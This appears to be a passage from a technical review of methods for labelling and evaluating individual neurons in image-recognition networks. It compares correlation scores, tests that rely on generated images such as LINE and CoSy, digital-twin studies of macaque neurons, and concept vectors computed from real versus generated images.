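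The size of the lead is less certain. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and its lead is larger when SigLIP also supplies the starting estimate. With the 1% start, its lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 is only 0.02, and each average has a standard error of just over 0.01. Oikarinen and Weng also developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect.

All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. INVERT's labels averaged an AUC of 0.96 in CoSy on neurons near the end of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, but their correlations here are 0.13 and 0.16. Although the two studies used different samples of neurons, one would expect scores this far apart if each label named only one of several things its neuron responds to. Rating errors probably lower the correlations too.

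Explanations score higher when they can use more concepts. In an automated comparison with SigLIP as the judge, Linear Explanations scored 0.30 on ViT-B/16 with one concept and 0.35 with an average of 1.8 concepts.

### A stricter standard for monkey neurons

A photograph collection can also provide a stricter standard for judging generated images. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in the macaque brain, then tested whether images generated from those descriptions would produce extreme responses. They studied neurons in V1, an early stage of visual processing where neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges, and V4, a later stage where they respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

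In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used recordings of neurons' electrical responses in monkeys looking at natural images. They combined these with "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. They found that many neurons have a raised resting activity, which one visual feature increases and another decreases. A description of such a neuron therefore needs to cover both ends of its response range.

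Lad and colleagues ran the rest of the study on the twins, so their results are predicted responses, and the monkeys never saw the generated images. A twin first predicted a neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A language model summarised captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predictions and wrote 15 prompts from the summary, and an image generator made a picture from each prompt. For neurons with enough resting activity, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs with the lowest predictions. The twin then predicted the response to each new picture in many rotations and slightly different sizes and positions.

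A description succeeded if the predicted response to the neuron's best picture was above the 95th percentile of predicted responses to photographs. For a description of what suppresses the neuron, the response had to be below the 5th percentile. A typical photograph falls at the 50th percentile. The last column gives the success rate for random photographs after the same search over positions.

| Area and direction | Threshold | Generated from description | Random photographs |
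|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The standard requires a high response, but only from the best picture. If 15 random photographs were judged the same way, about 54% of neurons would have at least one above the 95th percentile, even without the search over positions. The reported 8.8% is much lower, so the random photographs probably did not get the same number of chances. At the 99th percentile, 15 chances would give about 14%, still far below 84.4%, so luck cannot explain the V4 result.

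The twins may also differ from the neurons they model. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The 96.1% for V4 is therefore about half of all V4 neurons recorded. Lad and colleagues add that the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were all trained on similar kinds of images, which may make the descriptions look better than they are. Showing the generated images to monkeys would settle whether the descriptions hold for the real neurons.

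A description could be incomplete even if a picture reached the 99th percentile in a living brain. The top 1% of the collection contains 12,000 photographs, and the description may fit only some of them. If a judge rated those photographs against the description, the ratings would show how much it leaves out.

### Co-occurrence, rare concepts and judging errors

The correlation score can distinguish between two things that appear together only if the collection also includes photographs of one without the other. Suppose a neuron responds only to kitchen counters, and that 10 of 1,000 photographs show mugs, 9 of them on counters. If another 91 photographs show counters without mugs, the label "mug" has a correlation of only 0.27. If instead 100 of the 1,000 photographs show mugs, 90 of them on counters, and only 10 others show counters without mugs, the correlation rises to 0.89. The label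 "kitchen counter" would score 1 in both cases, but someone would have to think of testing it.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a more serious mistake of this kind. A neuron in a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays may seem to respond to cloudy areas in the lungs when it responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If that hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in the collection, the wrong label will score well. Removing the markings from some of the X-rays would help reveal the mistake, but adding more X-rays from the same hospitals would not.

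Rare concepts make scores imprecise even in large collections. Yan and colleagues derive limits on how far a measured score can be from the score on an unlimited supply of similar images. If a concept is in 10% of 50,000 photographs, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured AUC is within 0.02 of its true value. If the concept is in only 0.1%, or 50 photographs, the margin widens to 0.19. The typical error is smaller, but choosing the best of many candidate labels makes it more likely that the chosen label scored high by chance. With 1,000 candidates that are all this rare, the guaranteed margin widens to 0.33.

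For rare concepts, Yan and colleagues suggest switching to a score that needs fewer images. In their simulations, accuracy needed the fewest images to become precise. But accuracy fails both label tests, because a label that fits almost no images will agree, on most images, with a neuron that is almost always inactive. Collecting more photographs of the concept is safer, because a precise accuracy score can still be higher for the wrong label.

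The judge's mistakes can give a correct label a low score. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to a concept found in 50 of 50,000 photographs, and the judge recognises all 50 but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about 500. The correct label then gets a correlation of only 0.30. When a label for a rare concept scores low, it is therefore worth checking the photographs the judge accepted before rejecting the label.

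SigLIP's mistakes seem to matter more for broad categories. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced ImageNet's own labels with SigLIP's estimates, the correlation score still ranked correct labels above wrong ones almost perfectly for the 1,000 classes, at 0.97 instead of 1.00. With 400 units for broader categories added, the same replacement lowered the figure from 0.94 to 0.70. Online workers may not know specialised terms, and the instructions for "ground beetle" told them to look the term up if they did not know it. Oikarinen and colleagues advise recruiting experts for specialised fields, which for medical images would cost far more than $0.72 per label.

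## The same image generator in labelling and testing: LINE

The correlation score needs no generated images, so it is useful for checking labelling methods that use them. CoSy generates pictures to test a finished label, but a labelling method can also generate pictures of every label it is considering and keep the label whose pictures activate the neuron most. This lets it consider labels that no photograph collection covers, but testing the chosen label with similar pictures then provides no independent evidence for it.

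### Generated images for choosing and checking labels

Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, generates images in its last step. A captioning model first describes the whole and cropped photographs that activate a neuron most. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises the captions as five candidate labels. Stable Diffusion then generates ten images of each candidate, and the program ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron.

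For each candidate, the program averages the squared ranks of its five best images, and a lower average is better. If these images rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the average is 103/5 = 20.6. If they rank 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, it is 56.4. The best of the five candidates receives 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The program then multiplies each candidate's points by the average CLIP similarity between its images and the neuron's most strongly activating photographs. The second-place candidate can therefore win only if its average similarity is more than a third higher than the first-place candidate's.

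Bai and colleagues generate new images because these can expose spurious correlations in the photographs. If the photographs show mugs on wooden tables, for example, new images can help show whether the neuron responds to the mug or the table, provided that Stable Diffusion does not put the mugs on tables too. Multiplying by similarity slightly undermines this, because it favours images that repeat whatever the photographs have in common.

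To measure how much this step helps, Bai and colleagues had people rate labels for 200 neurons from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 for the first candidate label and 3.97 for the label chosen with generated images. For one neuron, the label changed from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". But in their main rating task, people compared each label with the ten images that activated the neuron most. If a table appears in all ten, "wooden table" will get a good rating whether or not the neuron responds to tables. Ratings of this kind therefore cannot show whether the generated images exposed any spurious correlations.

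*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) does not use generated images to choose labels. Its program masks the parts of each photograph irrelevant to the neuron, then uses CLIP to match the remaining regions with concepts. People rate the labels, but this is slow and expensive, so Srinivas and colleagues also developed an automatic check that uses generated images. A wrong label could still do well in this check if the neuron responds to the generator's style, but SAND does not search for such labels.

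SIEVE, the method Ji and colleagues used to separate "curly dense coat" from "small round beards", uses the same score to filter and evaluate labels. This score, the activation rate, is the share of a label's generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. SIEVE averages the rates of its candidate labels, discards the labels below the average and reports the average of the rest. If four labels have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Discarding the last two raises it to 0.85, although no label has improved.

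On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect's. Without the filter, SIEVE's rate was 73%. Ji and colleagues give no figure for CLIP-Dissect with the same filter. The two methods are almost tied on a measure that uses no generated images, the similarity between output neurons' labels and their class names (0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect). The filter raised SIEVE's similarity from 0.766 to 0.791, so it probably removes some bad labels.

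### LINE's loop

LINE uses generated images to search for new neuron labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues built it from the small language model Llama 3.1 8B and the image generator SDXL, which CoSy also uses. LINE needs the neuron's activations but not the network's weights.

The search starts from a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names. To choose them, LINE runs 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 classes through the network. It takes the five classes with the highest average activation and adds five random ones for variety. SDXL then draws images of all ten, and the neuron's average activation on these images is each name's starting score. Each round of the search has four steps:

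1. The language model receives the scoreboard and a list of the labels it has already proposed. It writes a short explanation of what the highest-scoring labels share and proposes a new label of one to three words.
2. SDXL draws five images from the prompt "A realistic photo of a [label], [angle], [lighting]". LINE picks the angle at random from four options, such as "aerial view", and the lighting from three, such as "studio lighting".
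3. LINE runs the five images through the network and records the neuron's activations.
4. The average of the five activations becomes the label's score, and the label joins the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model receives the three best labels and proposes a label for what they have in common. LINE scores this label in the same way and returns the highest-scoring label on the scoreboard. The process takes about six to nine minutes per neuron, and SDXL accounts for 88% of the computing time.

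Zaigrajew and colleagues score labels by average activation because it needs no control images and AUC often reaches its maximum. On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons, and the rest were ImageNet class names from the starting scoreboard. When LINE could choose its starting names from only 10% of the classes, the language model's share rose to as much as 58%, and AUC fell by at most 0.06.

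### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues fully record the search for a label for neuron 1255, near the end of a ResNet50 trained on Places365. On the starting scoreboard, "pool table" scored 0.88, "dumbbell" 0.72, "barbell" 0.62 and "parallel bars" 0.35. The other six names, including "beer glass" and "chocolate sauce", scored 0.27 or less.

| Round | Proposed label | Score |
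|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 3, the language model associated a pool table, a dumbbell and a barbell with exercise equipment on a flat surface. "Flat surface" was no longer allowed, so it chose the use of weights as the common feature. The resulting label, "weightlifting", scored 66% higher than "pool table", and no later proposal scored nearly as high. Three of the ten rounds produced labels that were already on the starting scoreboard.

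Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search follows the best-scoring idea and neglects others. After round 3, almost every proposal was about weights or bars, so LINE did not explain why pool tables activate the neuron. The neuron may respond to two separate things. It may instead respond to rooms where people exercise or play games, since the network was trained to recognise scenes. Pictures of weightlifting are likely to show a gym, while pictures of "iron" or "heavy bar" may not. LINE never proposed "gym", and an empty gym would be a good matched control for "weightlifting".

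### Searching for what the test rewards

LINE searches for labels whose SDXL images strongly activate a neuron, and CoSy gives such labels high scores. A high CoSy score for LINE could therefore mean that its labels describe the neuron well, or only that SDXL happens to draw them in a way the neuron responds to.

CoSy removes some of the luck in LINE's search. LINE compares up to 21 labels using only five images for each. If all 21 were equally good, the highest average activation would still be about 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, where the standard deviation is that of activations across images of one label. LINE also uses a fixed random seed for each label, so generating the images again would give the same result. CoSy generates 50 images from its own prompt, so a label that won by luck tends to lose its advantage.

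A label can still gain an advantage from the way SDXL tends to depict it. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 when an image shows a mug and by 0.8 when the background is blurred. SDXL's images for "mug" all show a mug, and 20% have a blurred background, so their average activation is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. Its images for "latte art" show a mug only half the time but always have a blurred background, so their average is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. LINE will choose "latte art", and CoSy will also score it higher, however many images SDXL generates. A generator that blurred 20% of the backgrounds for both labels would give "latte art" an average of only 0.66 and leave "mug" at 1.16.

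The problem can also arise from the subject matter. For neuron 589 of the Places365 ResNet50, LINE's label "rapeseed" had an AUC of 0.99, CLIP-Dissect's "green" had 0.94 and INVERT's "butterfly" had 0.81. Pictures of all three could easily contain green plants. LINE may then favour whichever label produces the plants that activate the neuron most strongly, even if a simpler label describes the neuron better.

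### Replacing SDXL with FLUX

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE might be exploiting the test. They therefore ran LINE again with FLUX, a newer generator, and scored both sets of labels with CoSy, which still used SDXL, and with the correlation score. For another comparison, they took the best label from the starting scoreboard, without any proposals from the language model.

The table shows averages over 600 neurons from six networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues print the correlations multiplied by ten, so their 0.47 is 0.047 here.

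| Labels | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting vocabulary only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Switching to FLUX lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.93, which removed about a fifth of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect. The drop was small, but AUC and MAD both fell on all six networks. LINE with FLUX still had a higher AUC than every other method on every network. It also had the highest MAD on every network except the ResNet18 trained on Places365, where it scored 3.51 and CLIP-Dissect scored 3.63.

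The correlation score does not favour SDXL in the same way. When FLUX replaced SDXL, the score rose on three networks and fell on three, and the overall average barely changed. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the choice of generator matters only when the test uses a matching one. Their conclusion fits the results and suggests that most of LINE's lead in CoSy does not depend on LINE and CoSy both using SDXL specifically. The lead may still depend on traits that SDXL and FLUX images have in common.

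LINE had more than half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect before the language model proposed any labels. The starting vocabulary alone gives an AUC of 0.90, and LINE initially uses photographs to select five of the ten names. The language model's proposals added 0.05 to the AUC, with gains on all six networks. They added only 0.002 to the correlation, which was higher with the starting vocabulary alone on three of the networks. The proposals clearly produce labels whose SDXL images activate the neurons more, but there is little sign that these labels fit the neurons' activations on photographs any better.

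### Correlations close to zero

A correlation of 0.047 means that a label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. It is also far below the correlations in Oikarinen and colleagues' study with online workers. CLIP-Dissect's labels for neurons in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 averaged at least 0.15 in that study, but only 0.033 in this one. Both studies tested the same labelling method, so much of the gap probably comes from how they measured the fit between labels and neurons.

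One likely reason is that Zaigrajew and colleagues seem to use SigLIP's similarity directly, whereas Oikarinen and Weng first convert it into a probability that the photograph shows the concept. The raw similarity varies a good deal even among photographs that do not show the concept. If a neuron responded perfectly to a concept found in 0.1% of photographs, and the similarity averaged three standard deviations higher for these photographs than for the others, the correct label would have a correlation of only about 0.09.

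A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that LINE's labels are wrong. But if even a perfect label can score below 0.1, scores can differ only slightly between methods. The three versions of LINE average 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045, each with a standard error of about 0.002, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report significance tests for CoSy's scores but not for the correlations. The three versions may be equally good, or they may differ in ways that this form of the score is too crude to detect. All three score well above CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which both average 0.024.

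LINE's lead over Describe-and-Dissect is less secure. A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's original code hurt its results on the two vision transformers. On the four convolutional networks, which the bug did not affect, its correlations average 0.058 and LINE's 0.056, although LINE's AUC is far higher, at 0.95 against 0.83. Zaigrajew and colleagues do not expect a fix to close the gap with LINE. This seems right for AUC, but the two methods' correlations are already about the same on the convolutional networks.

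Broad labels may explain why the two scores disagree. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that Describe-and-Dissect often produces overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". Pictures generated from such a description may include many creatures that do not activate the neuron, which lowers the AUC. But the description can also fit a large share of the photographs that activate the neuron, including those that activate it only moderately, which raises the correlation. LINE's narrower labels have an advantage on AUC, which hardly penalises a label for leaving out some of what activates the neuron.

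Zaigrajew and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the correlation score and either AUC or MAD for LINE's own labels. With AUC, this is partly because most of the labels score close to 1 and so vary little. MAD has no upper limit, but its relationship with the correlation is also weak. A LINE label that does very well in CoSy is therefore hardly more likely than the others to describe the neuron's activations across a photograph collection. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that future methods might produce more useful labels by searching for a high correlation instead of a high average activation.

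Combining labels makes the difference between the scores especially clear. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three best labels on each scoreboard with "and", the average AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, while the correlation rose by half, from 0.047 to 0.072, and increased on every network. A single label probably misses much of what these neurons respond to, and AUC barely reflects this. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make the three-part labels their main method, because such labels can be overly complicated or consist of synonyms.

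### The look of each generator

Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared the images themselves, using 100 neurons from the Places365 ResNet50. Each generator had a recognisable style. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, tended to produce photorealistic images. SDXL and FLUX produced more stylised ones, and FLUX's looked the most like film stills. In the example they show, the subject remained clear despite the differences in style.

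FLUX's images of the winning labels activated the neurons slightly more than SDXL's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.80). SDXL's images activated them significantly more than those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (p = 0.04), even though Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were the most realistic. SDXL may draw the concepts more clearly, or the neurons may respond to its style. Measuring activations on images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 that don't show the concept would help to separate these explanations.

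The words that LINE adds to its prompts to vary the images can also change the result. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for very abstract concepts, the lighting and camera angle often overshadow the concept. A prompt for "flat surface" with "aerial view" and "cinematic lighting" could produce a dramatic landscape. If so, the low score of "flat surface" in the search for neuron 1255's label is weak evidence of how the neuron responds to flat surfaces. "Weightlifting" avoids this problem because a generator can show it from any angle. The search therefore favours concrete labels, even when an abstract one would describe the neuron better.

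Random angles also make the comparison between labels less fair. If LINE chooses the angle separately for each image, about 24% of labels will have no extreme close-up among their five images, while about 10% will have at least three. A neuron that responds to close-ups will tend to respond more strongly to images from the second group, regardless of what the labels describe. Using the same five combinations of angle and lighting for every label would remove this difference and still give varied images.

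### Scoring with generators that LINE never used

Zaigrajew and colleagues changed the generator to FLUX in LINE but not in CoSy. They did not score the two sets of labels with FLUX images, so it is unclear why the labels found with FLUX did worse. If SDXL leads to better labels, its labels should also score higher on FLUX test images. If the advantage comes from using the same generator for labelling and testing, the labels found with FLUX should score higher on those images instead.

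A stronger test would score every label on images from several generators that the labelling method never used. For LINE with SDXL, the test images could come from FLUX, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least one generator of a different design. A label like "latte art" in the example above would lose its advantage with any generator that drew latte art without the blurred background. Results should be reported separately for each generator and neuron, because the average AUC can be 0.93 even if a few labels work with only one generator.

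Even several new generators may share a fault. For instance, most of them might draw weightlifters in gyms, so each should also supply matched controls, such as gyms without weights. New generators would help less in specialised fields. When Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite photographs, the generated images differed visibly from the real ones in perspective and texture. SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 75% for this network, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The rates for CLIP-Dissect's labels were 43% and 57%. For a network like this, agreement between generators would be weak evidence for a label, and real photographs would be a better test.

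## Real and generated images of 41 concepts compared

A direct way to check generated images is to compare them with photographs of the same concepts. Astolfi and colleagues did this for 41 concepts, with images from three generators. They compared the images using concept vectors, which cover all the neurons in a layer at once.

### Concept vectors

A layer with n neurons gives each image n activations, so each image is a point in n-dimensional space. A concept vector is a direction in this space that leads from images without the concept to images with it. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the mean activations of negative examples, such as random images, from the mean activations of the concept images.

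Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to red. Three photographs of striped things have activations (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 2), with a mean of (3, 3). The negative examples have a mean of (1, 1). The concept vector for "striped" is then (3, 3) − (1, 1) = (2, 2), which points as much towards red as towards stripes, because the striped things in the photographs were mostly red. If generated images of striped things have a mean of (3, 1), their vector is (2, 0), which points towards stripes alone. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 4 / (√8 × 2), or about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

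A single neuron is one axis of this space, and a concept vector can combine all the axes. A label test looks for the concept that a given neuron responds to, while a concept vector shows how the whole layer responds to a given concept. But each entry of a difference-of-means vector is one neuron's mean activation on the concept images minus its mean on the negatives, which is MAD before the division by the standard deviation.

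The original method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), trains a simple classifier to separate the concept images from the negatives and uses the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's vector. This direction can include neurons that have nothing to do with the concept. If one neuron responds to both stripes and brightness and another only to brightness, the classifier separates the images best by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's. The vector then gives the second neuron a negative weight, although stripes do not affect it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al., 2025) proposes a different way of computing the vectors that focuses only on the concept's own signal.

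Astolfi and colleagues used differences of means. Their main results come from Visual-TCAV, which first averages each neuron's activation over image positions, as most label tests do. They also report results for a version of TCAV that keeps the positions separate.

### Photographs, prompts and networks

The 41 concepts comprise 13 textures from the Describable Textures Dataset, 10 materials from the Flickr Material Database, 10 concepts from ImageNet and 8 for which Astolfi and colleagues collected photographs with search engines. Each concept has 50 to 120 photographs, for a total of 3,860. Three generators, Flux 1.1 Schnell, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD 3.5), each made 200 images per concept. Generating and editing the images took about 20 hours, and GPT-Image-1 cost about $150 to use.

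The generators received one prompt for objects and another for textures. The object prompt was for a realistic photo of the object "in its natural setting", with few distractions in the background. The texture prompt was for a close-up that the concept fills or dominates, preferably with "realistic, rich, colorful surfaces". Both prompts can introduce confounds. For example, if the generators followed the texture prompt, their images of wood may be more colourful than photographs of wood.

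Astolfi and colleagues ran all the images through four ImageNet-trained networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt) and computed concept vectors in the last two convolutional layers of each. They used the same negative examples whether the concept images were real or generated.

### Different directions and less variety

The real and generated vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 for Flux, 0.54 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for SD 3.5. The standard deviation was about 0.2, so some concepts matched far better than others. With the TCAV version, the values Astolfi and colleagues list for each concept average only 0.44, 0.45 and 0.53. This version keeps positions separate, which probably lowers the similarity because the vectors then also differ if the concept appears in different parts of the pictures.

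The generated images were also more alike. Astolfi and colleagues split each set at random and computed a vector from each part. At every sample size they tried, two vectors from generated images of a concept were more similar than two from real images. CLIP showed the same pattern.

| Images compared by CLIP | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images of a concept with each other | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
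| Generated images with photographs of the concept | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Photographs of a concept with each other | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The gap between the first two rows also appeared in CoSy's check of SDXL, which did not include the figure in the last row. By the same calculation as for CoSy, low variety could explain the whole gap here only if the photographs had an average similarity of roughly 0.53 to 0.57. Their average is 0.74, so the generated images must also differ consistently from the photographs. Either set could be the cause, since the generators may add a glossy finish, or the photographs of a texture may all show only a few kinds of object.

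### Importance scores

Concept vectors are mostly used to explain a network's answers, for example by measuring how much stripes contribute to the answer "zebra". Astolfi and colleagues paired each concept with an ImageNet class and computed the concept's importance for that class, using both the vectors from real images and those from generated images. The Visual-TCAV importance score adds up the concept's contribution to the class over the parts of the image where the concept appears.

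The importance scores computed from real and generated images differed by 0.039 on average for Flux, 0.043 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.041 for SD 3.5. The scores from photographs average 0.071 across the 41 concepts, so the average difference for each generator is more than half the average score.

Generated images usually gave lower scores than photographs: for 33 of the 41 concepts with Flux, 38 with GPT-Image-1 and 34 with SD 3.5. The average scores with these generators were 0.043, 0.032 and 0.039 respectively. For the concept "spotted" and the class "dalmatian", the score was 0.171 with photographs and between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated images. An auditor who used only generated images might conclude that the networks hardly rely on spots to recognise dalmatians.

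Astolfi and colleagues also compared the distributions of the scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores below the same value. This difference was 20 percentage points for Flux, 32 for GPT-Image-1 and 25 for SD 3.5, all highly significant. The p-values may be too low, since many of the scores come from the same photographs, but the differences are large enough to matter.

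TCAV instead measures importance as the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class's score. This share can depend strongly on the source of the images. For "woven" and the class "overskirt", it was 0.05 with photographs and SD 3.5, 0.63 with Flux and 0.61 with GPT-Image-1. The Flux and GPT-Image-1 figures also varied greatly between networks.

### Removing the concept

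In the last comparison, Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to remove each concept from photographs of its class, such as the spots from pictures of dalmatians. They then recomputed the importance scores with the same concept vectors. If a vector represents the concept, its score should drop.

The average drop was 0.031 for the real vectors, 0.016 for Flux, 0.013 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.016 for SD 3.5. Astolfi and colleagues take the smaller drops for generated images as further evidence that these images do not capture the same concept. But the generated vectors had lower importance scores before editing. As a share of the average score before editing, the drop is about 44% for the real vectors and 37% to 41% for the generated ones. The smaller drops are therefore mostly due to the lower initial scores, and add little evidence of their own.

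The comparison also relies on the image editor to remove the concept and leave the rest of the picture alone, which image editors often fail to do. As a check, Astolfi and colleagues compared the drop in importance with the drop in the probability the network gave to the class. The two had a rank correlation of 0.66, so larger drops in one tended to accompany larger drops in the other. The edits therefore affected something the networks use, but they may have changed more than the concept. For example, removing "sphere" from a photograph of a golf ball may remove the ball itself, which would lower both numbers.

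### Concepts that transfer well and badly

The averages don't show the large differences between concepts and between generators. The table gives the similarity between the real and generated vectors for nine of the concepts.

| Concept | Source of the photographs | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waffled | Textures | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| guitarist | ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
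| steeple | ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| cloister | ImageNet | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| chequered | Textures | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| striped | Textures | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| glass | Materials | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| cast iron | Search engines | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| fin | Search engines | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

When results for a concept differ between generators, the generated images must be the cause, because the photographs and negatives are the same each time. GPT-Image-1 did badly on "cloister", Flux on "chequered" and SD 3.5 on "striped", so no generator is reliable for every concept. Astolfi and colleagues mention that GPT-Image-1 follows instructions precisely but often repeats a style.

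When all three generators do badly, the word or the photographs may be the cause. "Fin" can mean part of a fish, of a surfboard or of an aircraft, and the paired class, "tench", is a fish. "Cast iron" is a material, but it received the prompt for objects, which didn't specify what the object should be. If the generators produced stoves and the search engines returned frying pans, both sets of images would show cast iron correctly but produce different vectors.

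The similarity, averaged over the three generators, is 0.64 for the ImageNet concepts, 0.58 for the textures, 0.52 for the materials and 0.46 for the search-engine concepts. The commercial style of many search-engine photographs may partly explain why the similarity is lowest for those concepts.

### Fine-tuning on a few photographs

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. The researchers generated concept images from descriptive prompts and discarded faulty ones using a model that compares images with text. They concluded that generated images can produce faithful concept vectors, particularly for simpler concepts such as textures.

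The values Campi and colleagues report for 34 concepts average 0.69 with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 0.70 with SDXL Turbo. On the 32 concepts in both studies, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 0.69 in the earlier study, and the newer SD 3.5 averages 0.61 in the later one. These results give no reason to expect that a newer generator will solve the problem. They do not prove that generators have become worse, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the step that discards faulty images.

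The advantage of textures also depends on which concepts they are compared with. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 14 textures average 0.74. That is higher than the 0.53 average for the eight concepts for which Astolfi and colleagues later used search engines, but lower than the 0.78 average for the ten they took from ImageNet. Simplicity alone therefore does not explain which concepts transfer well.

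Campi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few real images of each concept. The average similarity rose to 0.78, and 27 of the 34 concepts improved. "Pen" rose from 0.32 to 0.93 and "striped" from 0.48 to 0.92. "Cast iron" rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, and "steeple" fell from 0.85 to 0.75.

Fine-tuning can correct a generator that draws the wrong thing for a word or only one version of a concept, but it can also make the generator reproduce the confounds in the real images. In the two-neuron example, fine-tuning on photographs of red striped things would make the generated images redder and move their vector from (2, 0) towards (2, 2). The similarity would rise from 0.71 towards 1, even though the vector would describe stripes less accurately.

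### The missing baseline

The two-neuron example also shows why we can't tell from a low similarity which set of images is better. The photographs had the confound in that example, but the similarity would still be 0.71 if the generated images were red and the photographs were not. Astolfi and colleagues treat the photographs as the standard, so they count every difference against the generators.

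Judging whether 0.54 to 0.59 is low requires knowing the similarity between vectors from two independent sets of photographs of the same concept. If that similarity were typically 0.55, generated images would be about as good a substitute as another set of photographs. If it were 0.9, they would be clearly worse.

Existing results put this baseline anywhere between almost 0 and more than 0.9. Campi and colleagues compared vectors from the same collection of real images and found similarities of 0.94 for "honeycombed", 0.93 for "taxi sign" and 0.89 for "newspaper". These figures are too high to serve as the baseline, because images from one collection tend to share confounds. They do suggest that chance variation between samples explains little of the gap between real and generated vectors. A stable vector also need not transfer well. The real vector for "taxi sign" is more stable than the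 one for "newspaper", but its generated vectors scored only 0.46 to 0.67, against 0.71 to 0.83 for "newspaper".

Ramaswamy and colleagues' vectors from ADE20K and Pascal are at the other extreme, with an average similarity below 0.1. The best match of the five concepts they list, "ceiling", reached only 0.27. These figures are not a fair baseline for the 41 concepts either, because the study used a scene-recognition network and vectors from trained classifiers, which can pick up unrelated neurons. Using this baseline would make generated images look like an excellent substitute.

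Using different photographs may change the importance scores as much as using a different generator. Astolfi and colleagues tested two similar concepts, "dotted" and "spotted", with the class "dalmatian". The importance was 0.012 for "dotted", with photographs from the texture collection, and 0.171 for "spotted", with photographs from search engines. This difference of 0.159 is about four times the average difference between real and generated images. The words are not exact synonyms, and the search results may include spotted animals, so a proper test would use two sets of photographs for the same word.

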